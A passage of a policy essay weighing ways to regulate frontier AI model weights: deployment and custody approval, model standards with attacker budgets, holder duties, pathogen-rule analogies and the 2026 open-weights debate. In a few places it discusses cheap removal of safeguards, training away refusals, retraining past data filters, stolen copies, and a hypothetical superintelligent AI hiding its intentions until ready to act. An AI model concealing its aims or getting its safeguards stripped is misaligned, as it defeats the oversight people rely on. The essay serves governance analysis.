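Someone could accept that copies escape and still deny that the law should attach to models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating the large companies that develop the most advanced AI. As an illustration, they suggest covering anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

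They first argue that lawmakers have trouble singling out dangerous models. California's vetoed SB 1047 identified them by the amount of computing used in training. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at coding and almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Training compute is also hard to measure, because a regulator would have to decide whether to count, for example, failed training runs or the computing used to produce artificial training data.

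A law triggered by dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to look for them. Under company-based rules, a developer could instead report regularly on any major new abilities in the models it trains, stores or deploys. No one would need to settle whether a modified model counts as a new one, a question the EU's one-third test handles awkwardly.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also object to the whole idea of bounding a model. They write that there is "no such thing as a safe model per se", and imagine a company with two models, a highly capable agent that knows nothing dangerous about biology and a much weaker model that has the biological knowledge. Each might pass a test, but the two together could be dangerous. A bound on each model does not cover the pair unless E, the class of surroundings defined earlier, includes access to the other model. Someone who steals or downloads the models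 can combine them in the same way.

Rules for companies would lower p, the chance that a copy gets out. They can require a developer to vet its staff and watch for insider threats. They can also protect secret training methods, which a competitor could steal and use to build an equally dangerous model without taking any weights. But the rules would do little about r₁ once a copy was out, because a programmer who strips a model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars falls far below a $1 billion threshold.

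Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the leaders, regulating the largest companies would still be necessary but might not be adequate. They write that strict rules on possessing powerful models "could conceivably be called for", but they consider such rules a serious risk to personal liberty and doubt the rules would work without close international cooperation. They say they have no very good answer. The spread they feared in 2025 seems to have begun in cybersecurity, since anyone can now download GLM-5.3.

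### Defences where the harm occurs

The law could instead lower r₁ by making the world harder to damage. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA can check each order for dangerous sequences, which hinders a bioterrorist regardless of which model gave the advice or who was running it. Tse and colleagues include such defenses in their test for release. A model crosses their threshold when its abilities, its likely users and the places it may run together exceed what a society can absorb. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a well-defended country and too dangerous in another, but a developer can't publish weights in only one of them.

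Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, doubts that defenders can keep up in biology. He worries that a capable enough model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even if everything went well. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid vaccines. If he is right, defences are a much better reason to relax a rule about hacking, where software companies can release fixes within days, than one about pathogens.

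Another option is to wait, as the blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, from August 2026. He expects that governments will ban open models after the first serious incident, and that fighting for a ban before then would use up political goodwill and fail. He would not wait if the danger were a superintelligent AI, because it would hide its intentions until it was ready to act, but he expects misuse to give warning. He reasons that an AI that makes bioterrorism 1,000 times more effective will come after one that makes it twice as effective, and that most bioterrorists have been incompetent. On Wikipedia's list of attacks by people other than governments, the median death toll is zero. Alexander concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that the warning might not come in time.

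Under this plan, a ban after the first disaster would stop later releases, but every copy already downloaded would remain. Waiting works if those copies are only mildly dangerous at that point and stay that way. But their holders can keep adding better tools and training, so a model that doubled the danger on the day of the ban might more than double it a year later.

### Four ways to write the law

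These objections suggest four designs. A regulator could approve only individual deployments. It could approve a deployment on condition that the operator keeps custody of the weights, and reassess the model whenever a copy moves. It could require a bound on the model itself that holds for modifications within a stated budget. Or the law could place duties on everyone who holds the weights, hosts the file or supplies the computing power.

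| | Deployment approval | Custody approval | Model standard | Holder duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must somebody prove? | The operator proves that the AI stays within limits in one setting. | The operator proves the same, and that it can keep the weights from a stated class of attacker. | The developer proves that the limits hold for every copy, in stated surroundings and up to a stated budget. | Each holder proves that its own set-up is safe. Hosts and chip owners prove that they check customers. |
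| Theft | The approval stays valid. The thief has none. | The operator reports the theft, and the regulator reassesses. | The limits hold if the thief spends less than the stated budget. | The thief is an unlicensed holder. Hosts and chip owners must refuse the copy if they recognise it. |
| Open release | Every downloader needs an approval. | The developer needs a case for every setting, since anyone may receive a copy. | Lawful if the proof covers everyone who may download the model. | Only licensed people may download, so the release is no longer open. |
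| Resale | The buyer needs an approval. | The regulator checks the buyer's custody and setting before the sale. | No new check within the stated surroundings. | The buyer needs a licence before receiving the file. |
| Redeployment by the same firm | The firm needs a new approval. | The firm needs a new approval, but its case for custody may still hold. | No new check within the stated surroundings. | The firm updates its licence. |

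Deployment approval is the easiest requirement to satisfy, because developers have their best evidence about the systems they run themselves, but it controls only r₀. If someone stole the model from the sealed data centre, the company would still be complying with the law and would have nothing further to prove. Running the stolen model would be illegal, but the thief would already have broken the law by taking it.

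Custody approval also controls p. Reassessment after a theft can't bring the copy back, and shutting down the company's own service wouldn't make the stolen copy safer and could deprive defenders of a useful tool. The design therefore applies mainly before a theft, when the operator has to estimate what a stolen copy could do and how likely a theft is. A regulator could also make the operator prepare warnings for the software makers and DNA suppliers who would need them.

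For an open release, custody approval becomes nearly the same as a model standard. Anyone will be able to get the weights, so the developer can't rely on its own staff or filters and has to base its case for approval on the model itself.

A model standard targets r₁ directly, but there is little evidence that leading models could meet a demanding one. The most durable filter in published tests withstood about 34 chip-hours of retraining, on a model far weaker than today's leading ones. No developer has shown that a leading general-purpose model would stay within useful limits on biology or hacking against someone with $1 million to spend. A legislator who set the standard's attacker budget at that level would in effect ban such models, including closed ones, because the standard applies to the weights regardless of who keeps them. If the budget were $100, nearly every model would pass, but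 the standard would stop almost no one.

Legal duties on people who hold copies of a model don't require a proof about the model, but somebody has to find those people. Tse and colleagues consider hosting sites and the businesses that deploy models the main remaining points of control after a release. A hosting site can remove a stripped model, and a cloud company can refuse a customer. Neither can control a copy on a private drive, so the police would have to search homes and offices for a file that hundreds of thousands of people may have downloaded lawfully. In the United States, a ban on publishing weights might also conflict with the First Amendment. Courts presume that advance bans on publication are unconstitutional, but they haven't settled how far free speech protection extends to AI models.

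A legislator can combine the designs, using custody approval for closed models and a model standard for open releases, with the same limit on total risk for both. Holder duties can then slow the spread of the largest models, since most of their users need rented chips. The combination doesn't meet the original demand to exclude an outcome everywhere. Only a design that prevents anyone from training the model does.

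### What ControlAI's clause would require

ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a submission to the US government, gives the clearest version of the ban on unbounded AI. The ban would forbid developing or deploying AI systems "unless a robust safety case can be made regarding their capabilities of concern". Since a safety case covers one context of use, the clause by itself amounts to deployment approval. The phrase "before they run it" in ControlAI's campaign summary is consistent with this reading. The company with the sealed data centre could comply, and would remain compliant even if its model were stolen.

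The American version of ControlAI's brief requires a developer who builds on a licensed model to declare the purpose and the sector, so redeploying a code checker as an email assistant would at least prompt a new application. The international version doesn't mention purposes, and approval is automatic for applications without a significant upgrade in capabilities. Removing a filter or training away refusals makes a model comply with more requests without making it more capable, so an applicant could argue that the altered model qualifies for automatic approval.

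The draft bill is closer to holder duties. Its ban on operating an artificial superintelligence applies no matter who built the system, and an individual who breaks it could go to prison for life. Designated suppliers of computing would keep a register of their customers, recording how much they supplied to each and any purpose they know of. All suppliers would have to report a suspected offence.

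ControlAI also put a measure aimed at the weights into the bill. Ministers would have to make developers filter their training data to reduce material that could improve an AI's abilities in areas such as hacking, manipulation and weapons development. This is a sensible choice because filtering has held up longest against retraining of the known methods. But the draft has no modification budget, and this requirement doesn't make developers show that the filter's effects would survive retraining.

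A version of the clause that covered copies might read like this:

*Nobody may hold, run or transfer the weights of an AI model with capabilities of concern unless a regulator has accepted a safety case. The case must cover each setting in which the holder will run the model, the chance that someone else obtains a copy, and what that person could do with it after spending up to a stated budget on changing it.*

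The three parts of the case correspond to r₀, p and r₁. A developer who wanted to publish the weights would have to put the chance of someone else obtaining a copy at 100%. The wording doesn't cover training, because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before it exists. Training would need a separate licence, and the developer would need an accepted case as soon as training produced weights worth stealing.

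### The comparison with dangerous pathogens

The United States already imposes duties on holders of another dangerous thing that multiplies. Federal rules on "select agents and toxins" cover listed pathogens and poisons. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service run the scheme.

Under eCFR's *§ 121.16 Transfers*, a listed biological agent may normally be sent only to a person or organisation registered for it, and one of the two agencies must authorise the transfer first. Sending an agent abroad also requires an export licence from the Commerce Department, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Transfer Guidance*.

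The scheme handles redeployment well. A laboratory doesn't need transfer approval to move an agent internally under a single registration, according to the human-pathogen rule on FindLaw. But the registration rules in eCFR require approval before the laboratory changes what it does with the agent, and the agency may first ask for an inspection or a new security plan. An AI firm under similar rules could freely move weights between its own data centres, but would need permission to turn the code checker into an email assistant.

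The rules have also dealt with people who already held a newly regulated agent. eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins* required anyone with SARS-CoV, Lujo virus or Chapare virus to notify the CDC by 4 December 2012. A law on models could set a similar deadline for existing copies. But laboratories that work with such viruses are few, professional and easy to find, whereas the page for GLM-5.3 alone showed more than 400,000 downloads in a month.

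The comparison with pathogens fails mainly because model weights are much easier to copy. Pathogens reproduce, so a thief needs only a small sample, but growing one takes a laboratory, skill and a willingness to risk infection, and sharing it means moving a physical object. Someone with a weight file can send a perfect copy in minutes or hours. An inspector can count a laboratory's freezers and check who has the keys, but can't tell from a company's disks whether someone copied the weights last year and took them home.

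In some ways, a weight file is more like a pathogen's genome written out as text. Scientists have published the genomes of many listed pathogens, and the select agent rules control organisms, toxins and certain genetic material rather than the written sequence. Turning a sequence into a living virus is still difficult, which gives regulators a physical step to control. For a model, the equivalent step is loading the file onto chips, which ordinary businesses own in large numbers.

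The pathogen rules are a reasonable guide for approving who holds a model's weights before anyone publishes them, but a poor one for controlling weights that are already public. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American companies at the frontier at between five and ten. Even with their hosting partners, that is a small enough group for a regulator to register and inspect, and the regulator could approve each transfer between them.

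### The dispute over open weights

A rule that follows the model would affect open developers most. In July 2026, much of the industry argued publicly against restricting them. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, an open Chinese model that came close to the best American ones at much lower cost. The Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies that it accused of distilling American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

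On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google and OpenAI joined the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) put the total at 235 companies by 2 August, but Anthropic did not sign.

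The signatories write that open models let small companies, universities and public bodies build on advanced AI without training their own, keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. Tse and colleagues add that open models can serve needs that closed services often neglect, such as working without reliable internet access and adapting to languages with few speakers. Some safety research also needs direct access to the weights. A rule that ended open release would take away all these benefits, including from people who never wanted help with anything dangerous.

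The letter concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but it disputes the conclusion drawn from this. It argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that many outside testers will find flaws a single company would miss, and that protections should respond to "real and demonstrated harms". Hugging Face used an open model to investigate the July break-in after the guardrails on American models got in the way, which is good evidence for the point about defenders.

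They also point out that closed models "can be breached". This is true, but it helps their case against restrictions less than they suggest. If someone can steal a closed model, its developer also needs an argument about what a copy could do. That is a reason to hold closed and open models to the same standard, which could mean stricter rules for closed models rather than looser rules for open ones.

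Amodei replied within days that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He thinks that banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would be pointless as a safety measure, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be terrorists or criminals. But he rejects the assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and considers the opposite at least as likely. He wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He adds that the testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to agree to it.

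Amodei doesn't say what should happen to an open model that fails. If a closed model fails, its developer can add a better filter and try again, but an open model needs a repair that survives in the weights. Amodei mentions training with removable blocks as a promising method. If no repair works, the developer can't publish the model. Alexander reads Amodei's reply similarly, calling it ambiguous, and says the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If that forecast is right, supporting only harmless open models would soon mean excluding the most capable ones.

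Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, suspect self-interest. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports their argument that closer scrutiny of open models could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release anything. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would gain from such a rule, but that doesn't make its claims about biology false. This conflict of interest is a good reason for a public body, rather than a competitor, to choose the limits and the modification budget. It is also a reason to demand proof of custody from closed developers, so that the rule doesn't burden only their rivals.

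The claim that a rule that bounds the model itself amounts to a ban on open release predates this dispute. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay on fast.ai, argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never cause harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. If the law demands such a guarantee, the essay argues, developers can comply only by letting nobody use the model directly and offering a narrow service like ChatGPT instead.

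The argument succeeds against a law that tries to exclude every misuse. It is weaker against a narrower standard that sets a short list of forbidden outcomes and a budget. AlphaFold would meet that standard, and so would many small language models that contain too little knowledge to be dangerous even after retraining. The narrow service wouldn't satisfy a strict law either, because somebody could still steal the weights behind it.

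For the most capable general models, though, the claim is currently largely correct. Their developers can't show that a well-funded group with the weights would be unable to unlock dangerous abilities, so a serious model standard would require them to keep the weights private until they can show this. Alexander accepts that some good safety policies will do incidental damage to open models, and asks the people who propose them to admit it. ControlAI's brief doesn't mention open release.
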